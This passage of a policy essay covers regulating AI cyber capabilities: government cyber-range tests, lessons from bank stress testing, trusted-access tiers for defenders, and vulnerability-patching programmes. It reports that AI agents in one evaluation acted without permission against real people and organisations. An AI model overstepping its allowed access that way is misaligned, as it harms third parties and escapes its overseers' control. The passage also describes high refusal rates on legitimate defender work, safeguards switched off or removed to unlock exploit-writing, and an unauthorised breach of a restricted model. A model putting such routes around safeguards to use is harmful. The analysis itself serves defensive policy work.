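GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. A thousand runs at that price would cost about $168,000, and an attacker with enough computing power could do them all at once. This makes the simultaneous attacks in the worked example more plausible, although real networks vary and the models in these runs had their safeguards switched off.

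Some features of the range made the attack easier than it should have been. Help Net Security reports that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines, and that AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials. The range also had no security team, and Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results don't show that a model could evade a capable one. But he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. AISI regards the results as a floor because a larger budget or a human guide could improve them. A regulator could reasonably conclude that the best models, without safeguards, can defeat a hardened network that no security team is monitoring. AISI has not yet measured on its ranges how much such monitoring would change the results.

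Academic researchers have begun to add defenders to tests of AI attackers. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) pits AI attackers against AI defenders, and one defender detected the intrusion after 32 minutes and contained it after 48. In another scenario, a defender running on Claude Opus 4.6 tripled the time the attacker needed by changing the network's passwords in advance, even though it had overlooked the monitoring equipment. In one case, early detection didn't help because the defender hadn't changed the monitoring system's default settings and had locked itself out. Defenders of this kind would let a regulator measure how much each improvement in defence slows an attack. However, the experiments are small, and an AI defender is a poor proxy for a tired human team at a water company.

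Realistic tests can be dangerous. During a routine evaluation, AISI allowed its agents internet access and discovered that they had acted without permission against real people and organisations. It worked with the code-hosting site GitHub to remove what one agent had left behind. A test environment for a system-level assessment therefore needs much stronger isolation than that evaluation had.

AISI studies society's weaknesses separately, through its Societal Resilience Team. AISI's *Navigating the uncharted* describes the team's plans to map where people use frontier AI, measure which groups and systems are most vulnerable, monitor how the risks change, and test possible remedies. That is a large part of a system-level assessment, but the team's four initial priorities are overreliance on AI for critical decisions, emotional dependence, fraud and crime, and financial instability, so attacks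 on infrastructure are mostly outside them. In April 2025, AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* also announced funding of up to £200,000 each for 20 outside research projects. A regulator would have to combine this kind of work with the cyber range results, using the same scenario for both.

### What bank supervisors have learned

Financial supervisors have tested for years whether institutions could survive events that haven't happened. In a bank stress test, the supervisor describes a severe recession, with figures for unemployment, house prices and interest rates. The supervisor or the bank estimates the bank's losses and checks whether the bank would still have enough capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. Because every bank faces the same scenario, the supervisor can compare the banks and add up their capital shortfalls across the system.

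The United States tested its 19 largest banks in 2009, during the financial crisis, and found that ten needed to raise about $75 billion between them. The Treasury had promised to supply the money if private investors wouldn't. The test matters because it has specific consequences for individual banks. Today the results help set how much capital each large American bank must hold, and a bank that falls short faces limits on dividends and bonuses.

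The main weakness of a stress test is the choice of scenario. European supervisors tested 91 banks in July 2010 and failed only seven. Both Irish banks in the test passed, but Ireland needed an international rescue that November, largely because of its banks. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed the July 2011 test and needed rescuing that October. In March 2023, rising interest rates helped bring down Silicon Valley Bank. The Federal Reserve's severe scenario from the year before had assumed very low rates, so the test would probably have missed the danger even if the bank had been subject to it. A water regulator could make the same mistake by preparing only for the previous year's ransomware.

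Threat-led penetration testing can assess what a calculation can't. The Bank of England introduced its scheme, CBEST, in 2014, and the European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. Specialists first study who would want to attack a particular bank and how. Hired hackers then imitate those attackers against the bank's live systems. Only a few people at the bank know about the test, so it also shows whether the security staff notice the attack and how they respond. Afterwards, the hackers and the staff review the attack together, and the bank writes a repair plan that its supervisor can follow up.

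A bank can't fail these tests the way it can fail a stress test, so it has less reason to hide its problems or choose gentle testers. If the hackers get in, the bank has to fix the weaknesses they used. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires the EU's more important financial firms to undergo such tests, generally every three years.

The tests take months and need skilled people who are hard to find, so supervisors can't test every institution. Unlike criminals, the hired hackers must obey the law and avoid damaging the bank. The detailed results are confidential for good reason, but this makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the scheme works. Three years is also a very long time between tests when a new version of a model can change the result within a month.

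A regulator could combine the two methods for the water supply. Every company would work through the same scenario and report its expected times to detect, deploy and recover. Testers would then attack a random sample of companies to check how accurate those reports were. Even a small sample would be informative. If the testers got into eight of ten companies, the regulator could be 95% confident that they could get into at least 44% of all companies. The testers should attack the real office networks but use replicas of the pump controls, because a mistake on the real controls could cut off the water.

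Penalties for a poor result need more thought here than in banking. A bank can sell shares or stop paying dividends, but a small public water company may have no money for repairs, and a fine would leave it with less. The promise of public money in 2009 is a better model than a fine. The regulator could offer engineers and funding after a bad result, and penalize only companies that then fail to carry out the agreed repairs.

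### Objections

Effects on the whole system are hard to attribute to one cause, which is a fair criticism of system-level assessment. Attackers rarely reveal which model they used, and a fall in break-ins might come from a restriction, a patch or the arrest of one gang. A regulator could partly solve this problem by introducing a defender programme in stages. If it chose 500 of the 1,000 companies at random to go first, it could compare them with the rest and would easily detect a fall in the time to deploy from 180 days to 90.

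Break-ins would be much harder to compare because serious ones are rare. If 2% of companies normally suffer one each year and the programme halves the rate, the regulator would expect ten in one group and five in the other, a difference that chance could easily produce. Attackers who found the first group harder to enter might also move on to the second, which would make the programme look better than it was. So the objection, though weak against claims about repair times, is strong against claims about total harm. Regulators should use estimates of total harm to compare policies, not to announce how many attacks a policy prevented.

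The second objection is that assessments are too slow. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the test, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, and that AISI said it "was solved the first time we used it". In February, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and later models exceeded that trend. At the estimated rate, a model released at the end of a five-month project could handle tasks about twice as long as one released at the start.

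But the rest of the assessment changes more slowly than the model. A regulator can keep its records of the water companies, their dependence on one supplier and the state of their backups up to date, and add new test results as they arrive. It also doesn't need to finish the assessment before acting. If it waited 60 days before starting the programme in the worked example, repairs would finish on day 150. A temporary restriction in place from the beginning would reduce exposure from 150 days to 30. The objection is therefore a good reason to restrict a new capability provisionally while assessors work, provided that the people making repairs keep their access.

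A third difficulty is that regulators have little data on rare catastrophes. An event with a 5% chance of happening each year has about a 60% chance of not happening in a decade (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60), so ten years without one are poor evidence of safety. Stress tests avoid part of the problem because they measure what would happen if the event occurred. For example, a regulator can find out whether a city could go a week without its main pumping station even if nobody knows how likely the station is to fail.

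It can't test scenarios that nobody has imagined, however, and it still needs some idea of probability to decide how much to spend. A guardrail mandate has the same problem, since nobody can count the catastrophes that a filter prevented. The lack of data matters most when the harm would be enormous and irreversible. A regulator could then reasonably restrict the capability until tests show that the defences hold.

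The most serious practical objection is that when responsibility is spread across many organisations, none of them is bound to act. Bengio and colleagues observe that the benefits of resilience are widely spread, so each organisation tends to invest too little in it. An assessment could conclude that the software's maintainers, 1,000 water companies, an AI developer and two ministries should all do more, and each could wait for the others. A guardrail mandate is much easier to enforce because it applies to one company, which either complies or does not. Even the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires assessments of systemic risks, places that duty on named platforms.

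Bank supervision avoids this problem by turning a finding about the whole system into duties for particular firms. A water regulator could do the same by making someone responsible for acting on each finding, with a deadline and consequences for missing it. The maintainers would have to publish a patch within a set number of days, each water company would have to install it, and the government would have to pay for those that couldn't afford to. This requires legal powers over all of them, and few AI regulators are likely to have any authority over water companies. A regulator with powers over only the AI developer can only advise everyone else, and may have to choose a restriction even when it concludes that faster repairs would be better.

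## How do trusted-access tiers work?

A trusted-access tier relaxes the guardrails for users who can prove their identity and purpose. Restrictions then do less damage to defence, because the developer can exempt the people making repairs. A criminal can copy a penetration tester's request, but will usually find it harder to produce professional certificates and a business registration. Demand for exemptions is high, since many defenders have run into high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

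### From application to revocation

The process starts with an identity check. Individuals applying to OpenAI photograph a government-issued ID, which an outside company, Persona, processes (Willison, 2026). Individuals applying to Anthropic's equivalent, the *Cyber Verification Program*, need the physical ID and may have to take a live selfie, according to its help page. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. These checks don't show that an applicant is honest, but they make suspension more effective, because an attacker who loses an account needs somebody else's documents to open another.

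Applicants then have to show a professional reason for access, and higher tiers require more evidence. For Anthropic's lowest tier, applicants describe their security work, and organisations also attest that they meet certain account-security rules. A company's in-house attack testers need the middle tier, and must prove that the company runs a serious security programme, for instance with a current certificate under the ISO/IEC 27001 security standard. They must also confirm that someone with authority over the target systems approves each test in advance, and supply testers' qualifications, published work or a redacted test report. A specialist testing firm can qualify with one piece of evidence in its own name, such as a recent public credit for discovering a flaw.

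This evidence shows that the applicant is a tester, but not that the owners of the systems they later test have agreed to it. The developer still relies mainly on the applicant's word for that consent.

The developer then assigns a tier. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. Anthropic gives applicants any lower tier they qualify for while it reviews the rest of the application. By the end of 2026 the two companies had similar tiers:

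| Level | OpenAI | Anthropic | Typical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reviewing code, patching known flaws |
| Lower tier | Daybreak Blue | Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis |
| Higher tier, for organisations | Daybreak Red | Red Team Access, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing |
| Highest level, for organisations | GPT-6 Cyber, with separate approval | Specialized Access, up to 25 users | Advanced research into flaws (OpenAI), attack tests on systems such as power grids (Anthropic) |

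A developer can unlock more of a model's abilities by switching off the classifiers that screen requests, or by training a version that refuses less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of both methods on advanced requests, such as building chains of exploits or getting round log-in checks. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, which removes the classifiers but leaves the model's trained refusals in place. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for Red users, completed 95.0%. One of OpenAI's sample requests was for a tool that decrypts the cookies in a Mac user's Chrome browser without triggering the usual permission prompts, which thieves and security testers would find equally useful. The test covers the kind of work that Red is for, so the 2.0% is weak evidence of how much Blue helps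 with incident response.

Some uses are prohibited at every tier. Anthropic's list includes extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data, and a published copy of an approval email from Anthropic (2026) also includes ransomware development.

After approval, the developer monitors how members use their access. Anthropic requires most members to let it retain their data, and its staff review warnings from automated systems. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes checking activity against intelligence sources to find attackers and compromised accounts. OpenAI also leaves the extra permissions off until an administrator enables them for particular staff or projects. An intruder who takes over an ordinary employee's account at an approved company therefore doesn't automatically get them.

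If the developer detects abuse, it can block more requests, cut the user's quota, make the user log in again, move them to a lower tier or remove access altogether. Revocation can work quickly because the model runs on the developer's servers, but it can't take back an exploit the model has already written. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes identity checks, logging and revocation for all use of the most capable systems, so that each use can be traced to an accountable party. Traceability strongly deters testers who could lose their careers, but does little to deter state-backed hackers using stolen identities.

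### How OpenAI's programme changed

OpenAI began piloting Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, alongside its GPT-5.3-Codex model. Individuals could verify their identity to have fewer requests refused, and research teams could express interest in an invitation-only level with more permissive models.

OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (14 April 2026) announced an expansion of trusted access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refused less security work and could analyse compiled programs for malware and flaws without their source code. Vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers got it first. OpenAI promised to use "clear, objective criteria" and argued that it shouldn't decide centrally who gets to defend themselves.

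Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's approach with Anthropic's decision to give Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations. The difference was smaller for OpenAI's best security tools. Willison pointed out that users still had to complete an extra application form to get them.

By June, OpenAI offered three levels of access to its GPT-5.5 generation: the standard model, the same model with safeguards adjusted for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised attack testing. In August it reorganised the verified levels as Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. It also told individual members to use hardware security keys from 1 September. These are physical devices that make a stolen password much less useful.

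Access to the newest models then narrowed, and many verified defenders could not get fewer refusals on the strongest ones. In August OpenAI described both Blue and Red as available to approved individuals, but by late November individuals could no longer apply for Red. Blue members got fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but on the flagship GPT-6 Astra they faced the same safeguards as unverified users unless their organisation also had Red approval. GPT-6.2 Astra required Red for everyone.

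OpenAI had some reason for caution. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that the company rated this model riskier than GPT-5.6-Cyber and released it only to selected Red customers at first, with the rest to follow. The model had helped write working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet. But the delay also affects defenders. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays a TechCrunch report that some researchers think the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage to attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

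### One model under two names

Anthropic offered the same underlying model as two products, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for selected defenders. This avoided training a second model, but anyone who gets past Fable 5's safeguards may gain much of the capability that Mythos 5 users have.

Training a special version for trusted users only partly avoids this problem. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into exploits. Sol did better on a test that combined finding flaws with reporting them and, under the standard limits, on a harder exploit test. The general model evidently already had much of the dangerous ability. A tier therefore can't replace the guardrails on the public version, because without them nobody would need to apply for trusted access.

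At first, security professionals needed a place in Project Glasswing to get access to Mythos, and verifying their identity wasn't enough. In July, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had a single level and covered only Opus and Sonnet models. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that Mythos 5 was available inside the company's Claude Security product.

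In October, Anthropic introduced its three tiers and included a Mythos model in all of them. The tier now determines which safeguards apply, and an independent researcher with Defense Access can use Mythos for malware analysis. Anthropic started with a much more restrictive release, but it became more open than OpenAI to individuals seeking this kind of access.

### Matching access to risk

Differential access is a strategy for giving defenders an advantage by deciding who gets which AI capabilities. It offers a developer three options:

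- **Promote access** for lower-risk capabilities. The developer makes the model widely available and may pay or help important defenders to adopt it.
- **Manage access** for medium-risk capabilities. The developer checks users' identities, controls what each can do and gives priority to defenders whose work protects others.
- **Deny by default** for the highest-risk capabilities. Only a few defenders get access, under strict security and constant monitoring.

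Defenders should have an advantage under every option. Even under the most restrictive one, where only the developer and a government could use the model, they could use it to look for weaknesses in a power company's network and tell the company what to fix.

The developer's choice also depends on how critical the defender is to society and how mature it is, meaning how securely and skilfully it could use the model. A small hospital, for example, is critical, but it may have nobody who can run an advanced model or protect the account. More powerful models generally require more mature users, so the hospital might get a code-review tool directly and rely on a security company for anything stronger.

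The commercial tiers roughly follow this pattern. Both companies offer ordinary code review to everyone, manage access to malware analysis, and deny their most permissive tools by default. But differential access starts from a security goal, such as protecting hospitals, and then looks for the defenders who could achieve it. The commercial tiers rely on application forms, which reach only those who already know about the scheme and have time to apply.

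### What an exemption gains and loses

In the earlier base-rate example, a filter applied to everyone blocked 4,950 of 99,000 legitimate requests and missed 50 of 1,000 attacker requests. Suppose verified users, who send 80% of the legitimate requests, are exempt from it. The filter then screens only 19,800 legitimate requests and blocks 5% of them, or 990.

Some attackers will get into the tier with false papers, stolen accounts or help from a dishonest employee. If 2% of 1,000 attacker requests come through verified accounts, all 20 succeed, along with 5% of the other 980. The number of successful requests rises from 50 to 69.

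| Arrangement | Legitimate requests blocked | Attacker requests that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Original filter for everyone | 4,950 | 50 |
| Verified users exempt, 2% of attacker requests through the tier | 990 | 69 |
| Verified users exempt, 10% of attacker requests through the tier | 990 | 145 |
| Verified users exempt (2%), stricter filter for everyone else | 2,970 | About 30 |

If 2% of attacker requests come through the tier, the exemption prevents 3,960 false blocks and lets through 19 more attacker requests, or about 208 false blocks prevented for each additional attacker success. The exemption is worthwhile if a successful attacker request does less than about 208 times the harm of a false block. Questions about malware in a log probably meet that condition, but a request to break into a power grid's controls may well not, which is a reason to keep such requests out of the ordinary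 tiers.

The result depends heavily on how many attackers get in. If 10% of attackers do, the exemption spares only about 42 legitimate requests per additional success. Attackers also have more reason to steal an account when the tier unlocks more, so the share who get in could rise as each success becomes more dangerous. Quick revocation would reduce the number of additional successes. If the developer cut off the compromised accounts halfway through their 20 requests, and the attackers sent the rest through the filter, the exemption would let through only about 9.5 more attacker requests than the original filter. The ratio would then double to about 417 legitimate requests spared per additional success.

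The last row shows a better use of the exemption, in which the developer also applies the stricter filter from the earlier example to everyone else. That filter blocks 99% of attacker requests and 15% of legitimate ones, and with the exemption in place, both kinds of error are lower than they were at the start. A regulator concerned about total errors should therefore consider tiers and filters together. However, the stricter filter makes unverified defenders' requests three times as likely to be blocked, and whether that is fair depends on why they are unverified.

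### Where tiers have failed

In April 2026, a small group gained access to Mythos Preview without Anthropic's permission. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that this happened on the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. According to a Bloomberg report relayed by Fortune (2026), one member of the group worked for a contractor to Anthropic. The group guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

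Better vetting of Glasswing's applicants wouldn't have prevented this, because the group didn't apply. Bloomberg found that the group had used the model continuously since its release, though not for cyberattacks, and could still use it. A monitoring system that looks only for harmful requests can easily miss an intruder who sends harmless ones, so developers also need to check who is connecting and from where. OpenAI now accepts requests to GPT-6 Cyber through its developer interface only from approved network addresses. This would probably make a similar intrusion harder, but a dishonest contractor working from an approved address could still get in.

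Tiers can also exclude legitimate defenders. A freelance penetration tester can't apply for the higher tier at either company, even with a strong record. Small firms have a better chance with Anthropic, though a new firm with one excellent tester would still fail. Anthropic accepts a business registration at least a year old, public information about the firm's services, two certified testers and a recent piece of redacted client evidence.

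Foreign defenders face obstacles they can't remove themselves. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists a country's legal environment and the risks of diversion and compelled access among the factors considered. It also calls for more caution with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. These concerns are reasonable, since even an honest company may have to hand over its log-in details if a government demands them. But a hospital's security contractor can't rebut a judgement about its country by proving its own good conduct.

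Security companies can use the model on behalf of some defenders who don't qualify for access or couldn't use it well. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes partners such as Accenture and NCC Group doing this for customers, who never get direct access. Anthropic also approves managed services in which a firm's staff use Claude and give the customer only a finished report or patch. This seems sensible for a small hospital, but it makes the partner's account an attractive target for attackers, and it doesn't help freelance testers who want to compete with the partner.

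Verification can also take too long in an emergency. By December, Anthropic aimed to decide Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, but high demand was delaying the second group. It set no target for the top tier. Even a two-day check would have been too slow for Hugging Face's responders, who finished their analysis within hours once they had a model that didn't refuse. Approved applicants may wait longer still, because an administrator must often turn on the access, and Mythos takes about five more business days to reach customers of outside cloud providers. Anthropic's seat limits could also interrupt access during an attack. If an organisation using the developer console adds people and exceeds the limit for Red Team Access, all its workspaces lose the programme's access until the number falls.

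The remaining problem is confidential data. Monitoring works best when the developer can keep and inspect what users send, but incident logs may contain passwords or patients' records. OpenAI warned in April that it might not offer its permissive models for uses that leave it with no record, especially through other companies' platforms. Anthropic exempts some organisations from its retention rule and plans to let eligible customers store the data on cloud systems they control, though this option wasn't generally available by December. It looks like a good compromise if investigators can get the records quickly, because it would preserve evidence while keeping the data out of the developer's own storage.

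### What a regulator could require of a tier

Developers design these tiers voluntarily, and laws on safety frameworks may not cover decisions about who gets access. OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber three days after it delayed Astra because of Astra's cyber capabilities. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* notes that the company's safety framework covers how capable a model is, not who gets to use it. A regulator could set rules for access without deciding each application.

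Regulators could require developers to publish their criteria for access, including what evidence normally suffices for each tier. Anthropic already gives detailed lists of acceptable evidence. OpenAI considers how much an applicant could strengthen the cybersecurity ecosystem, which makes its decisions much harder to predict and may favour large companies. Regulators could also ask developers to report approval rates and waiting times by country and size of organisation. Developers would have to keep some of their fraud checks secret so that attackers don't learn which forgeries work, but they could still publish the standard for genuine applicants.

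Applicants also need a way to contest a decision. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, and approved members can report a suspected false block through a form. Neither option provides an independent review. Anthropic also reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Immediate suspension is sometimes necessary, since waiting for a hearing would leave a stolen account open. The developer could suspend access first, give a reason within a day, and have someone who wasn't involved in the decision review it. For rejected applications, the review could take longer and involve an outside body.

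The best emergency measure would be approval in advance, as Hugging Face's advice to have a model ready implies. But hospitals that haven't applied will still have emergencies, so a regulator could require developers to offer 72 hours of provisional access when a national incident-response agency confirms that an organisation is under attack. The access could cover log and malware analysis but not exploit writing, so an attacker who faked an emergency would gain little. OpenAI set a partial precedent for such help after attacks on American water systems, when it offered affected states and utilities Daybreak access and technical assistance.

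A developer that offers a trusted-access tier has less reason to fix filters that block legitimate work, because it can ask the people affected to prove who they are. Anthropic didn't intend Fable 5's safeguards to block malware analysis, but by October it was warning that its classifiers might interrupt such work on its generally available models, and advising professionals to apply for verification. A regulator could keep developers from neglecting these errors by requiring them to report false blocks separately for verified and unverified users.

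Developers should also report misuse within each tier, including how many verified accounts they suspended, why, and how long the misuse had lasted. These figures would include only detected misuse, so a low count might mean that few users misused their access or that monitoring was poor. A regulator could check by hiring testers to apply with false papers and to send suspicious requests from approved accounts. The example assumed that 2% of attacker requests come through verified accounts, but nobody has published a reliable figure. If tests suggested the share was nearer 10%, the regulator could require stronger checks for the tier concerned and leave the others as they are.

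## What do defenders need besides access to a model?

An approved security team can use a capable model to find flaws in its software, but someone still has to confirm each flaw, then write, test and install a patch. People do most of that work and can't keep up. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that progress in software security used to depend on how quickly people could find flaws, and now depends on how quickly they can verify, disclose and patch them. A defender access programme is meant to help by giving defenders money, tools or staff along with the model.

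### One flaw from discovery to repair

On 19 August 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz used AI models to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs many of the world's websites. Within two days, they confirmed that the flaw let an outsider, without logging in, run commands on sites built with Drupal or WordPress. They reported it on 24 August. PHP's team acknowledged the report on 21 September and released patches on 21 October. Willison (2026) reproduces the researchers' timeline.

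Discovery and checking took five days, waiting for a reply took 28, and the fix took 30. A model that found flaws instantly would have saved at most five of those 63 days. Wiz published the flaw the day the patch came out, so website owners had to install the patch before attackers learned to use the flaw.

| Step | How a model can help | What else determines the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Searches the code and demonstrates the flaw | Permission to test, and a computing budget |
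| Triage | Reproduces the flaw, spots duplicates, suggests a severity | A maintainer who knows whether attackers can reach the faulty code |
| Patch | Drafts the correction | Review by someone responsible for the software |
| Testing | Writes and runs tests | Realistic equipment to test on |
| Deployment | Lists the machines that need the patch | Staff, money and a time when the system can stop |

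Triage, the sorting of reports by validity and urgency, is already partly automated. *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* (Felix Ng, 2026) describes HackenProof, a platform that pays researchers for reporting flaws and uses AI to triage 70% of submissions without human help. The number of reports it received each month had more than doubled since the previous December. But the people who maintain open-source software (code that anyone may read and reuse) are often volunteers with no such system. Several told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. A serious flaw found by Anthropic's Mythos Preview model takes two weeks to patch on average.

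Testing patches is slow because a bad patch can do as much damage as an attack. Ee and Kraprayoon cite a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that disrupted airports in 2024. A hospital has to check that a patch won't stop a scanner or an infusion pump. It may also have to take the machine out of use to install the patch, and staff have to decide which patients should wait because a model can't make that decision.

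Companies that repair their own code avoid some of these delays. Anthropic says customers of its Claude Security product patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they didn't depend on outside volunteers.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started the best-documented defender programme on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations.

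Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, announced a second, broader group of about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic chose organisations where an attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. In October, Anthropic moved existing members into its highest access tier.

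By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Anthropic did not report how many of these had been fixed in total, but it did report that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model.

Anthropic separately scans open-source projects and publishes more complete figures for them. The May figures in this table come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic's dashboard (2026).

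| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed valid in that review | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

By November, maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them, up from 6% in May. A flaw counts as patched once a maintainer has released a fix, though Anthropic warns that users may not have installed it.

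Anthropic engaged six outside security firms, which reviewed the 6,376 candidates and confirmed 94% of them. That share includes flaws that had already been reported and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, and it is weak evidence about the 3,225 reports that went to maintainers without this review. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), he analysed 34, found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low in severity. Curl is only one project, but its results suggest that maintainers should expect to confirm a much smaller share of reports than 94%.

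Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, compared the totals with Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. In November, the ledger had 7,349 entries, including 1,654 duplicates and 419 that Anthropic had withdrawn. It listed only 217 as fixed, about a third of the number on the dashboard. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an earlier check, covers findings that both Anthropic's model Claude and the maintainers had rated for severity. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings.

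The partners' 10,000 flaws are much harder to check. Schneier (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*) objects that the company asks the public to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic replies that publishing details before users have the patches would put them at risk, which is a good reason for delay but leaves the total unverified. The evidence from Firefox is again firmer. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier Claude model found 22 flaws in two weeks, and Mozilla itself rated 14 of them high in severity.

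Glasswing has clearly found real and serious flaws, but there is much less evidence that it has made software safer overall. Part of the reason may be how Anthropic divided its support, with credits worth up to 25 times its donations. Partners can use the credits to find flaws and write patches, but not to pay volunteers to review them. In March, seven technology companies, including Anthropic, had given $12.5 million specifically to help maintainers triage and repair flaws, according to the Atlantic Council (2026), a think tank. Anthropic said in June that it would shift its support towards repairs. Its next major tool, released in October, lets maintainers request a scan but still leaves them to triage the results, the work for which people are scarcest.

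### Triage, translation and distribution

A complete record of patches wouldn't help a hospital that has nobody to install them. Ee and Kraprayoon call such places "trailing-edge organisations", which run critical services or hold sensitive data but have old systems and too little money for security. Many of them could hope to go unnoticed when skilled attackers were scarce, but cheap AI attacks may end that. Ee and Kraprayoon want a government-backed effort, modelled on the American programme that sped up Covid-19 vaccines, with three tasks.

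They use "triage" to mean deciding which defenders to help first. A government could start with the cloud and security companies that already serve thousands of customers, or with energy, water, transport and communications, where an attack would have the most serious consequences. Recovery time matters too, since a well-protected power grid may return within hours while a water plant takes days. They would also prioritize software that many sectors share, because one compromised package can expose everyone who installed it.

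Translation means turning a model into a tool that works in a particular setting. A water company's engineers, for example, need a tool that works with their pumps and fits their maintenance schedule. They can't experiment on the live controls, so Ee and Kraprayoon suggest that national laboratories provide digital twins, software replicas of physical systems, for testing. Operators would then try the tools and report problems, and people would keep control of critical decisions until the tools had proved reliable.

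Distribution means getting the finished tools to organisations that couldn't install them alone. Governments could pay for engineers to work inside hospitals and utilities, or create a national service programme that trains people for this work. Security vendors have little reason to do it without help, because these customers are small, varied and short of money.

The UPGRADE programme is an example of translation. ARPA-H, the American government's agency for ambitious health research, is investing more than $40 million in tools that automatically detect and patch flaws in hospital equipment. Equipment manufacturers, security experts and hospital IT staff work on the programme together, and one team is building digital twins of whole hospitals. Staff could use these to check whether a patch breaks a device before the patched device is used on a patient, which would address the main obstacle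 to hospital patching. Ee and Kraprayoon describe the programme's design but give no results, so it is better evidence of how to organise this work than of how much safer it makes hospitals.

### The clearinghouse and Gold Eagle

The American government has concentrated on coordinating reports of flaws. President Trump's executive order of 2 June gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. According to the law firm Steptoe (2026), the clearinghouse's members are the Treasury, defence and homeland security secretaries, the National Cyber Director, and the heads of the National Security Agency and of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. They are to keep organisations from scanning the same software twice, find and validate flaws, and prioritise repairs and the distribution of patches.

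The White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse as Gold Eagle on 14 July. It said Gold Eagle had begun to collect and prioritise flaws, but gave no numbers. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that Gold Eagle mainly coordinates and doesn't direct companies to fix anything. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the administration didn't identify the participating companies, though Anthropic said it would take part.

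In August, CISA and the Treasury introduced software to sort vulnerability reports. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) explains that it takes in reports, checks them and removes duplicates. Reports that meet CISA's standards become cases on VINCE, the platform the agency already used to coordinate disclosure with software vendors. This should spare vendors some junk reports, but it doesn't give them more people to write patches.

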